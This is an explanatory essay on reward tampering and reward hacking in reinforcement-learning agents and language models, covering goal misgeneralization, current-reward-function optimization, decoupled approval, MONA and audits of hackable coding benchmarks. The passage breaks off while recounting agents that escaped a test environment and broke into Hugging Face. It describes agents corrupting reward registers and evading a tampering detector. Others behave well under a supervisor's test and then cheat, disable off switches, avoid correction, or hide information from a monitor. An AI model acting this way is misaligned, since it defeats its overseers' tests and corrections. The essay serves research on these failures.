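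Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts litter in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's active computations are mostly about litter, so the update strengthens those. Later, the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It judges that plan by its existing concern with litter and rejects it, because training itself to press buttons would lead it to collect less litter. Turner compares this to a person who understands how addictive a drug is and so never tries it.

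This part of the argument applies only to a fairly sophisticated robot, one that can foresee how a reward would change it. The first part, about which computations an update strengthens, also applies to much simpler agents.

Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This argument answers a possible objection, that selecting policies for high reward should produce policies that aim at it.

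### CoinRun and stand-ins for the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this ambiguity with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They trained the agent with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

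Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In a follow-up experiment with the same amount of training, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

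The policy had learned to move right, rather than to reach the end or seek the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic had learned to value the wall rather than the coin: it gave its highest estimates near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

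Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that accompany reward in training and are easier to learn than the real goal, perhaps because they use simpler features or occur more often. In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agents still collected every key when half the keys were useless.

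Reward is one of many goals an agent could learn in place of the intended one. It fits the training data perfectly, but so does anything else that always accompanies it, and reward may be harder to represent. The CoinRun network receives only the game's pixels as input, not the reward used to update it. The experiment shows that a high training score doesn't establish which goal the agent learned, but it can't show whether such an agent would tamper with its reward, because the game offers no way to do so.

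Some goals other than reward would also lead to tampering. Suppose a coding agent trains in a sandbox where it can't edit the tests. It might learn to pursue correct code, a test runner that prints "passed", or reward. All three goals earn the same score in the sandbox. Once the tests become editable, an agent that wants the runner to print "passed" could tamper with them just as easily as one that wants reward.

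More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Performance improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Varied training is harder to use against tampering. The agent still gets reward for reaching the coin when the coin moves, but if training includes a working lever, the agent gets reward for pulling it. To teach the agent to do the task instead of pulling the lever, designers need a second source of reward that the lever can't affect.

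### Planners can value tampering before they try it

Turner's post treats AIXI as an exception, an explicit reward maximizer that real training does not approach. Others think the exception is much broader. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI systems that would learn somewhat as brains do, has discussed model-based agents in several posts. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a planner that rates its plans with a learned value function, which predicts future reward, because the real reward function can't score a plan the agent hasn't tried. The value function therefore determines what the agent wants, and experience keeps adjusting that function to match reward.

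Whether this agent tampers depends on what its value function assigns value to. One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* argued that a cleaning robot that values a litter-free room would reject tampering, because breaking its camera leaves the litter where it is. Another replied that nothing guarantees such a value function. A model that learned to predict reward, and correctly predicted the reward from tampering, could rate tampering highly.

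The lever example can show both outcomes. Suppose a planner predicts each step's reward as

predicted reward = w₁ × (work done) + w₂ × (reading on the score register)

In the benchmark, both quantities are 1 when the agent works and 0 when it idles, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. If the planner then learns that a live lever sets the register to 10, it will value pulling and then working at p(9 + 81w₂). If p is one half, this exceeds the 10 points from working without pulling once w₂ is above about 14%. If gradient descent starts both weights at zero and trains them together, each ends up at one half, so the planner pulls the first live lever whose effect it has learned.

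The order of learning can reverse this. If the planner learns about work first, w₁ reaches 1 and the prediction error disappears, so w₂ stays at zero when the register comes into view later. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". He also expects timing to matter, since value tends to attach to events just before the reward, and he thinks learning may favour predictors that are simple functions of the senses. He thinks an agent is more likely to have a weak desire for reward alongside other desires than to want only reward.

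Byrnes argued both sides in *Self-dialogue*. He first compares the agent to a smoker who hears that e-cigarettes are just as satisfying as ordinary ones, but cheaper and healthier, and wants them before trying one. Similarly, an agent could want to seize its reward button as soon as it learned what the button did. He then objects that the same reasoning would make an AI that values only paperclips give them up for reward, and that smokers may partly value the cigarettes themselves. Byrnes finally concedes that an agent moved to a place where it can wirehead "might or might not" plan to do so.

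He is more confident if the agent has already experienced the effect. In *Reward button alignment*, he argues that a capable planner would need only a few rewards from a button it can see being pressed to start planning skilfully for more, just as a person needs only one good meal at a restaurant to work out how to get back there. Telling the agent about the button would not be enough.

His later post *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* is more pessimistic. It argues that powerful model-based agents would find unexpected, high-reward plans on the first try, including plans to escape human control. Byrnes acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive, because RL algorithms don't generally find the best possible policy. He also distinguishes these agents from current language models, whose abilities he thinks come mostly from pretraining on text.

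Byrnes's reply therefore applies to agents that search through plans and rate them with a learned value function. A policy like the one in CoinRun has no separate planner that uses the critic to rate plans, so the reply gives little reason to expect such a policy to pull a lever it has never learned to pull.

### Learning that continues in deployment

A learner that keeps updating in deployment can pick up tampering by chance, as the lever example showed, and this requires no interest in reward. With p at one half, a live pull earns 35 more than work on average, so the average update is

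+35απ(1 − π)

which is thirty-five times as strong as the benchmark's push in the other direction. If the learner followed the average update with the same step size, it would lose the benefit of its benchmark training in one thirty-fifth of the time.

This is Turner's mechanism applied to a different action, and Turner accepts it. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do. After that, the AI might protect its existing goals by not experimenting with the button, which Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration".

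That defence works only for agents that plan and have a goal to protect. An agent that samples its actions from a policy-gradient network will occasionally pull the lever by chance. It cannot prevent the update that follows, so its safety depends on whether anything in deployment can reward it for tampering.

### Whether broad training favours reward-seeking

Training on many different tasks could also make reward a more likely goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "training-gamer" for an AI that understands its training process and aims at reward within the current episode. Some training-gamers would value reward for its own sake, while others, which he calls schemers, would seek it to gain power later. He thinks AIs trained on careless human feedback could plausibly become training-gamers, and that those seeking reward for its own sake "will plausibly try to seize control of the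 reward process".

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains how diverse training could favour agents that seek reward. An agent can get high reward in one environment by moving right and in another by finding cheese, but an agent with only such habits does badly in an environment where none of them works. An agent that works out what the new grader rewards, and does it, will do better there, and training will strengthen that approach.

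Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task, with 100 successful episodes of each. A habit specific to one task gets at most 100 strengthening updates, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could get 100,000 if it was active every time. The main condition for this advantage, according to a comment on *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, is that updates to the general habit in one environment carry over to the others.

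Turner's reply about red objects weakens as the number of tasks grows, because fewer things accompany reward in all of them, but it still partly holds. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motive for each would be enough to get high reward. "Make the tests pass" and "please the rating model" could together cover a lot of training. Many current models also finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they keep more of the behaviour they learned from text.

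The argument for broad training applies best to a single large model that learns many tasks and already knows what a grader is, and hardly at all to an agent trained on one Atari game. Turner has since conceded that the original post overlooked the fact that language models know the concept of reward before RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current AIs as somewhat incoherent but increasingly centred on performing well in training and evaluations.

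A real reward-seeker would tamper readily. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one that finds a bug allowing it to overwrite the reward used for training. It would use the bug even if the tests still failed and the logged score stayed low. It is less clear what it would do in a deployment with no reward at all, though it might act as if it were still in training.

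### What would count against the view

If Turner is right, agents with equal benchmark scores could tamper at very different rates, depending on which habits their training strengthened. A higher score alone would therefore be a poor predictor of tampering. Tampering should become common mainly where training has already rewarded it, or where the agent learned to pursue a proxy, such as a "passed" message, that it can get by tampering with the reward channel.

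Researchers could test this by giving fixed policies a live lever and varying the probability p that it works. A policy that acts from habit should pull about equally often at p = 0.05 and p = 0.5. A reward-seeker that knows the odds should pull much more often once p passes 1/9. If agents that had never tampered successfully responded to the odds this way, and those with better benchmark scores did so more reliably, that would be strong evidence against the view.

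Turner has proposed a demanding test along similar lines. When an agent could either finish a task or get more reward, but not both, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would have to interfere with the reward signal itself, after ordinary RL and without instructions or examples telling it to maximize reward. Hardcoding the answers to a test would not count, because that is gaming the test without interfering with the reward signal.

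Redwood Research suggests "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training process in an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believed the offer should set its reward to the maximum. But it might not believe the offer, and training against the test could make it more suspicious. A schemer would also have a reason to refuse, since accepting could keep it from being deployed.

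## The view that the learning rule matters more than its strength

Better optimization leads to tampering only if tampering increases whatever the agent optimizes. A group of researchers, most of them at Google's AI lab DeepMind, have designed learning rules under which tampering doesn't do this. In their view, an agent with such a rule could become far more capable without gaining a reason to tamper, while an agent with an ordinary rule has a reason as soon as it can alter its reward. Benchmark scores would then be a poor predictor of tampering, because two algorithms could earn the same score even if only one of them would tamper when able to alter its reward.

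### Equal scores, opposite choices

Suppose the lever from the earlier example always works (p = 1) and replaces the reward program with one that returns 10 at every step. An agent that maximizes observed return will pull it, because it gets 90 by doing so, compared with 10 from honest work.

Another agent plans just as well but scores every imagined future with its current reward program, which gives 1 for a step of work and 0 for idling. It predicts that a pull would make the register read 10, but gives the plan no credit for that. Since pulling wastes a step, any plan that includes a pull scores at most 9, so the agent works for all ten steps.

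In symbols, let R(S; Θ) be the reward that a program with settings Θ gives in state S, and let Θₜ be the settings in force at step t. At the first step, the two agents maximize

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and Σ R(Sₜ; Θ₁)

In the benchmark, nothing can change the program, so Θₜ always equals Θ₁. The two sums are therefore equal for every possible plan, and both agents score 10.

### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

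Everitt and colleagues call the second design current-reward-function optimization. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code, and they analyze it with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

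An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. This test can rule an incentive out but can't establish one, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For an ordinary agent with an editable reward program, two of the paths are

action → later state → later reward

action → later reward program → later reward

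The designers want the agent to use the upper path, and tampering uses the lower one. Current-reward-function optimization removes the last arrow of the lower path by computing later rewards with the present program, which the agent's next action can't change.

However, an indirect incentive remains. Changing the agent's program would change how it acts later, and so which states come about, and its current program rates those states. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to stop anyone from changing its program, including the people who are supposed to correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if it would always follow its current program, even if that program is later changed.

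They compare the designs in a small grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. At first, the program wrongly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects it, and stepping on certain tiles flips its settings.

| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Uses its present program and foresees the effect of changes on its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
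| Uses its present program and ignores the effect of changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The middle row shows that removing one incentive to tamper can leave another, since avoiding a correction is also a form of tampering. The agent in the last row does what its designers want, but it would not protect a good program from an accident.

These results hold for agents of any capability, which is the main attraction of the approach, but they depend on assumptions, including that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the program, the agent might edit it to convince them that it would cooperate. The method also does not prevent the agent from exploiting false inputs. A self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived gets full reward from its current, unedited program. Everitt and colleagues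 suggest computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs, since a car that knows about the bug should not believe it has arrived. That requires a program that can interpret those beliefs correctly, and nobody yet knows how hard it would be to build one for a large neural network.

### Rewards made of blocks

REALab, the block world that Kumar and colleagues built, let researchers test trained agents as well as ideal ones. Each register is a pair of blocks that stores one piece of feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks.

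The system records a value by placing the offset block at the corresponding distance from the base block's original position. It reads the value by measuring the offset block's distance from the base block's current position. Moving the offset block therefore causes an error only until the next value is recorded, but moving the base block causes a permanent error. If the agent dragged the base block 50 units away from the offset block, every apple worth 1 would then read as 51.

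In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10, and the agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

Kumar and colleagues describe three agents that learned this task from different kinds of feedback:

- The reward learner received the change in its score at each step. It consistently went straight to the registers and carried them away, ignoring the apples.
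- The imitator received a demonstrator's action for each situation and learned to copy it. It collected apples and ignored the registers.
- The value-advice agent received a rating of how good an action would be in the long run, and maximized that rating one step at a time. It collected apples until its route brought it right beside a register, which it then picked up and carried around.

Each of the value-advice agent's choices counted only for its immediate effect on the rating, so the agent had a reason to move a register within reach, which changed the rating at once, but no reason to walk towards one farther away.

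The imitator's good behaviour is less well explained. In theory, it could have jammed its register so that the demonstrator always seemed to do the same easily copied thing. Kumar and colleagues did not see this happen, and they say it is unclear whether the imitator's update rule should lead to it. The imitator also collected fewer apples than the demonstrator.

### Asking about one action while taking another

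Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove the value-advice agent's remaining incentive to tamper. In their method, a supervisor gives approval, which is a rating that accounts for an action's long-term consequences. An ordinary approval learner takes an action and then receives a rating for it, so the action may corrupt its own rating. A decoupled learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and updates only on that rating.

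The first step of the lever example shows why this helps. In it, the supervisor rates working at 10 and pulling at 9, their true returns, and a pull adds 81 to the next rating.

| Action taken | Rating if the agent asks about working | Rating if the agent asks about pulling |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 10 | 9 |
| Pulls | 91 | 90 |

An ordinary approval learner always asks about what it has just done, so it compares 10 for working with 90 for pulling. A decoupled learner encounters all four cases, and working gets the higher rating in both rows. If it pulls with probability π, the average rating is 10 + 81π for working and 9 + 81π for pulling. Its average update towards pulling is therefore

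απ(1 − π) [(9 + 81π) − (10 + 81π)] = −απ(1 − π)

This is the same push against pulling the lever that a policy-gradient learner gets in the benchmark, where the lever does nothing. The ordinary approval learner's update is +80απ(1 − π).

Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for corruption that adds the same amount c to every rating, whatever the question. Writing k for the action the agent asks about, the corruption contributes

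E[c ∇log π(k)] = E[c] · E[∇log π(k)] = 0

to the average update. The expectation splits in two because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The second factor is zero because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely.

This works as long as the supervisor doesn't rate a tampering action above the honest one, even if it fails to recognize the tampering. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, considers this a fairly weak requirement.

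The experiments used the apple task. An episode counted as tampering if a register's reading ever differed by more than 10 from the value written to it. (Q-learning, in the table, estimates the value of each action in each state and usually picks the highest.)

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary RL with reward in registers | 78% | 1.0 |
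| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The top two rows use the same base algorithm. It earned the best return in the table when its reward was secure and the worst when its reward was in registers. Its 6% tampering rate in the secure case is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident, and the decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

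Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when Uesato and colleagues replaced reward with approval and had the agent optimize one step at a time. They warn that this may depend on the task, because one-step optimization is enough only if the registers lie away from the best route. Removing decoupled Q-learning's correction for how often the agent asks about each action, a small change to the learning rule, raised tampering from 12% to 19%, although the feedback function stayed the same.

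The penalty did not prevent tampering. When tested on an ordinary agent that had already learned to tamper, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. The penalty had lowered the reward for obvious tampering, but the agent still optimized the reading on the register.

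### What decoupling assumes

The approval in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task with secure reward. In most real uses no such network exists, so people would have to supply the ratings, including for actions the agent never took. The decoupled agents' good scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work with a fallible supervisor.

Corruption may also depend on the question, as when a pull replaces every rating with the same fixed number. The push against pulling then becomes −απ(1 − π)². This still has the right sign, but it shrinks if the agent pulls often, because ratings that arrive after a pull contain no information.

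A worse case is a pull that adds its 81 points only to questions about pulling. An assistant might do something similar by persuading its user to approve of persuasion. For the pull, the average update is απ(1 − π)(81π − 1), which is negative only if the agent pulls less than about 1.2% of the time. A learner that starts below that rate will tend to stop pulling, and one that starts above it will tend to pull more often. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and suspect that a version of their guarantee holds when these actions are rare enough.

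The Alignment Newsletter review raises a different problem. REALab resets after every episode, so an agent can tamper by accident, receive no reinforcement for it and start again with working registers. In deployment, an agent that overwrites its reward program may do permanent damage the first time. Shah thinks removing the incentive would help more with systems that reason about actions before taking them, since such systems might never try tampering.

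### Standard algorithms can diverge too

Even an algorithm with an ordinary design can behave differently once something interferes with it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is not always the one carried out, perhaps because a supervisor overrides it. Such an agent might learn to get around the interference, which is a problem similar to reward tampering but not the same.

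The paper compares four algorithms: Q-learning, two variants of Sarsa, and evolution strategies. Q-learning updates an action's value using the best next action, whether or not the agent will get to take it. Sarsa uses a next action that follows from current behaviour. In "Empirical Sarsa" this is the action actually carried out, after any override, and in "Virtual Sarsa" it is drawn from the agent's own policy. Evolution strategies ignore individual steps and favour whole policies that earn more total reward.

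When nobody overrides the agent's actions, the objectives behind all four algorithms have the same solution. Langlois and Everitt proved that, with overrides, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without them, provided the algorithms explore enough. Evolution strategies optimize for the most reward given the overrides. Empirical Sarsa falls in between because it avoids future situations where it predicts an override but does nothing to disguise its current action.

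In one experiment, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment swapped its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent could act in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent received −3. The last two columns of the table follow from these payoffs.

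| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Mean reward without supervisor | Mean reward with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 2.8 | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the supervisor's test and cheat afterwards, although nothing in the algorithm refers to supervisors or deception. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because they get caught and so reveal the flaw.

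Whether ignoring interference is safer depends on the environment. In a grid with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored the damage to their later actions, while the other two avoided it. Designers therefore need to know which kind of interference an agent will meet before they can choose the safer algorithm.

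### An outer loop can expose a hidden incentive

Training often includes more than one learning process. An outer process may adjust the learning rate, or discard weak copies of an agent and duplicate strong ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding such a process can change an agent's behaviour completely, even when the reward stays the same.

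In their test, the agent could cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next one by a full point. This resembles pulling a lever, because the agent gives something up now to change a later reward. The researchers set the agent to optimize only its current reward, so it should always have defected. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method almost always did.

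They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that usually cooperates tends to have a higher reward when the copies are compared, because it is still benefiting from its previous move. Population-based training can therefore spread cooperation even though the agent's own learning process discourages it. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the comparisons were frequent.

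Even without an outer loop, Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so its value estimates gave too much weight to cooperating after cooperating (a reward of 0) and defecting after defecting (a reward of −½). As a result, the current action got credit that belonged to the previous one. An algorithm designed to be short-sighted can therefore still learn to give up immediate reward for later reward.

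Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its readers' interests and determined which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers faster, and their interests ended up further from where they started. If accuracy were the only measure, population-based training would look like the better algorithm.

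Population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, it changed them less. The learner's strength therefore mattered too, since only fairly good learners could use the incentive that the outer loop had exposed.

The proposed remedy was to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This largely worked in the simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. It did not work well in the news simulation.

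### MONA and language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied one-step optimization and approval to language models in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Each action's training signal is its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The signal excludes rewards from later steps.

When the lever is live, ordinary RL credits a pull with the 90 points that follow. Under MONA, a pull gets 0 immediately and 9 from an overseer who expects honest work afterwards, while working gets 1 immediately and the same 9 from the overseer. The overseer doesn't need to know that the lever is live. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current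 action.

The clearest case of tampering in the MONA paper occurs in a grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect two rewards. The one-step MONA agent pushed in one box without blocking the camera. Agents that optimized over more steps at a time were more likely to block it.

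The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary RL taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to get through. The MONA model had a lower observed return but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used exactly the same rewards, so the difference came from how training assigned credit, and ranking the two models by observed return would have put the worse one first. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that RL had something to improve, which makes this a less natural test of current systems.)

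In the other, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

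The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues computed it by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and using the result, the hidden signals came back, because the summary could influence the frozen copy's decision. Approval that relies fully on real outcomes would turn MONA back into ordinary RL. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up that reproduces the camera experiment, starts from the range between these extremes.

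MONA also has no effect on cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. Designers can make the steps smaller, but then they rely more on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer can't see why an unusual action is good, the agent won't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they do not recommend the method for current systems.

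### When the weights stop changing

Once a policy is fixed, the learning rule can affect its behavior only through past training. Decoupled and ordinary approval learning have the same average update when nothing corrupts the feedback. If two agents train with these rules in a benchmark that offers no way to tamper, and then stop learning, there is no systematic reason for them to respond differently to a chance to tamper in deployment. The rules produce different behavior only if tampering is possible during training or learning continues in deployment. Current-reward-function optimization is an exception when the agent still plans in deployment, because it determines how the agent evaluates each plan.

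An agent can have goals that favour tampering even if its learning rule never rewards tampering. Turner argues that reward need not become an agent's goal, and the same argument applies to the approval an agent trains on. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue reward hacks that its RL training did not encourage, for instance because of a character its developers had given it. A coding agent that already wanted its test runner to print "passed" could keep that goal through MONA training in a sandbox and still tamper later.

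## Whether the reward stays out of reach in training, testing and use

A sandbox protects an agent's tests only if the agent can't change their results from inside it. Many sandboxes don't meet this condition, including some used in well-known benchmarks, so the secure-feedback assumption can be false long before anyone deploys the agent.

### Bugs in games

Researchers first ran into this problem in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from people who improve programs by mutation and selection, many of whose programs evolved to exploit bugs. For example, when Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim, some succeeded by exploiting cases that the physics simulator handled badly. Researchers usually discovered such bugs only when a program exploited them.

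In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks on eight Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. It makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each, and moves the weights towards the 50 best copies. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, one network finished the first level and then kept hopping, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed towards a million.

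That network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, while the networks from the algorithm's other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The higher-scoring network could not trigger the bug reliably. Its score was low in 22 of the 30 games, so nearly all of its average came from the other eight.

The swimming creatures and the *Q\*bert* network both gamed their reward. The network could only move the joystick, and the emulator kept reading the score as usual. However, Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused the bug. If the hops had corrupted the memory that holds the score, the same behaviour would have been tampering, and no one could have told the difference from the score alone.

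### Coding benchmarks that trust the agent's workspace

Unlike an agent that can only move a joystick, a coding agent can create files and run programs, often on the same virtual machine where the benchmark later checks its work.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an auditing tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and similar work. Each exploit had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and could use only information and actions available to an agent taking the test.

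All ten benchmarks were exploitable. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. It also listed 219 separate flaws, though many affected only one task and some were not exploitable on their own.

The successful exploits most often worked because the grader shared an environment with the agent or relied on output the agent could influence. SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, has the second problem. It runs its tests in a container that includes the agent's changes and accepts the results from that container.

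Some of the exploits involved gaming instead of tampering. On MLE-Bench and WebArena, the main flaws were answers the agent could look up and scoring rules that accepted wrong work, so an agent could exploit them while the grader ran as designed. On the other eight benchmarks, the main flaw was a shared environment, trusted output, or a grader that executed what the agent submitted. These flaws generally let an agent tamper.

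The audit measured opportunities for exploits and how well an agent could find them when instructed to, not how often agents tamper when simply taking the test. Wang and colleagues do cite one inflated result, IQuest-Coder-V1's reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, or somewhat higher if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. This was also gaming, because the model found the answers without altering the grader.

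### Wrong answers that earned reward

A test that an agent can pass without solving the task can do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the agent learns from the result. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix and counted a task as hackable if any patch behaved differently from the fix.

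By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same, so the hackability rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. The definition is also broad, since a patch could count as a hack even if it differed from the reference only in some obscure case. For 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches gave a different result from the reference on an input mentioned in the bug report.

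Rajan also examined training data for an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The agent had learned from 5,016 recorded attempts, which its developers kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 attempts whose code differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% of them gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of a list. A language model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests. The figure for a second training set, R2E-Gym, was 5.4%.

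One wrong fix made an exception for the exact path the test checked. Another recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. These cases were mostly gaming, because the tests ran as written but failed to catch the error. All the reviewers were language models. The rate in the first set ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how one combines the first two reviews.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, gives figures for tampering itself. An automated reviewer examined a model's attempts at software tasks used for training. It flagged tampering with the tests in 3.69% of attempts, and tampering with the program that runs them in 8.25%. Some flagged attempts may not have corrupted a result, because the reviewer was looking for behaviours that could lead to hacking.

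The Qwen Team had already closed some of the obvious leaks. The flagged attempts passed less often than the overall rate of 60%, at 47% for those that tampered with tests and 41% for those that tampered with the test program. These averages do not establish whether a training update would encourage or discourage tampering, because methods such as GRPO compare attempts at the same task. The model may have tampered mostly on tasks it found hard, where even a 41% pass rate could be an improvement.

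Turner expects tampering to become common mainly where training has rewarded it. Leaky training environments can reward tampering even if the developers believe their tests are secure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

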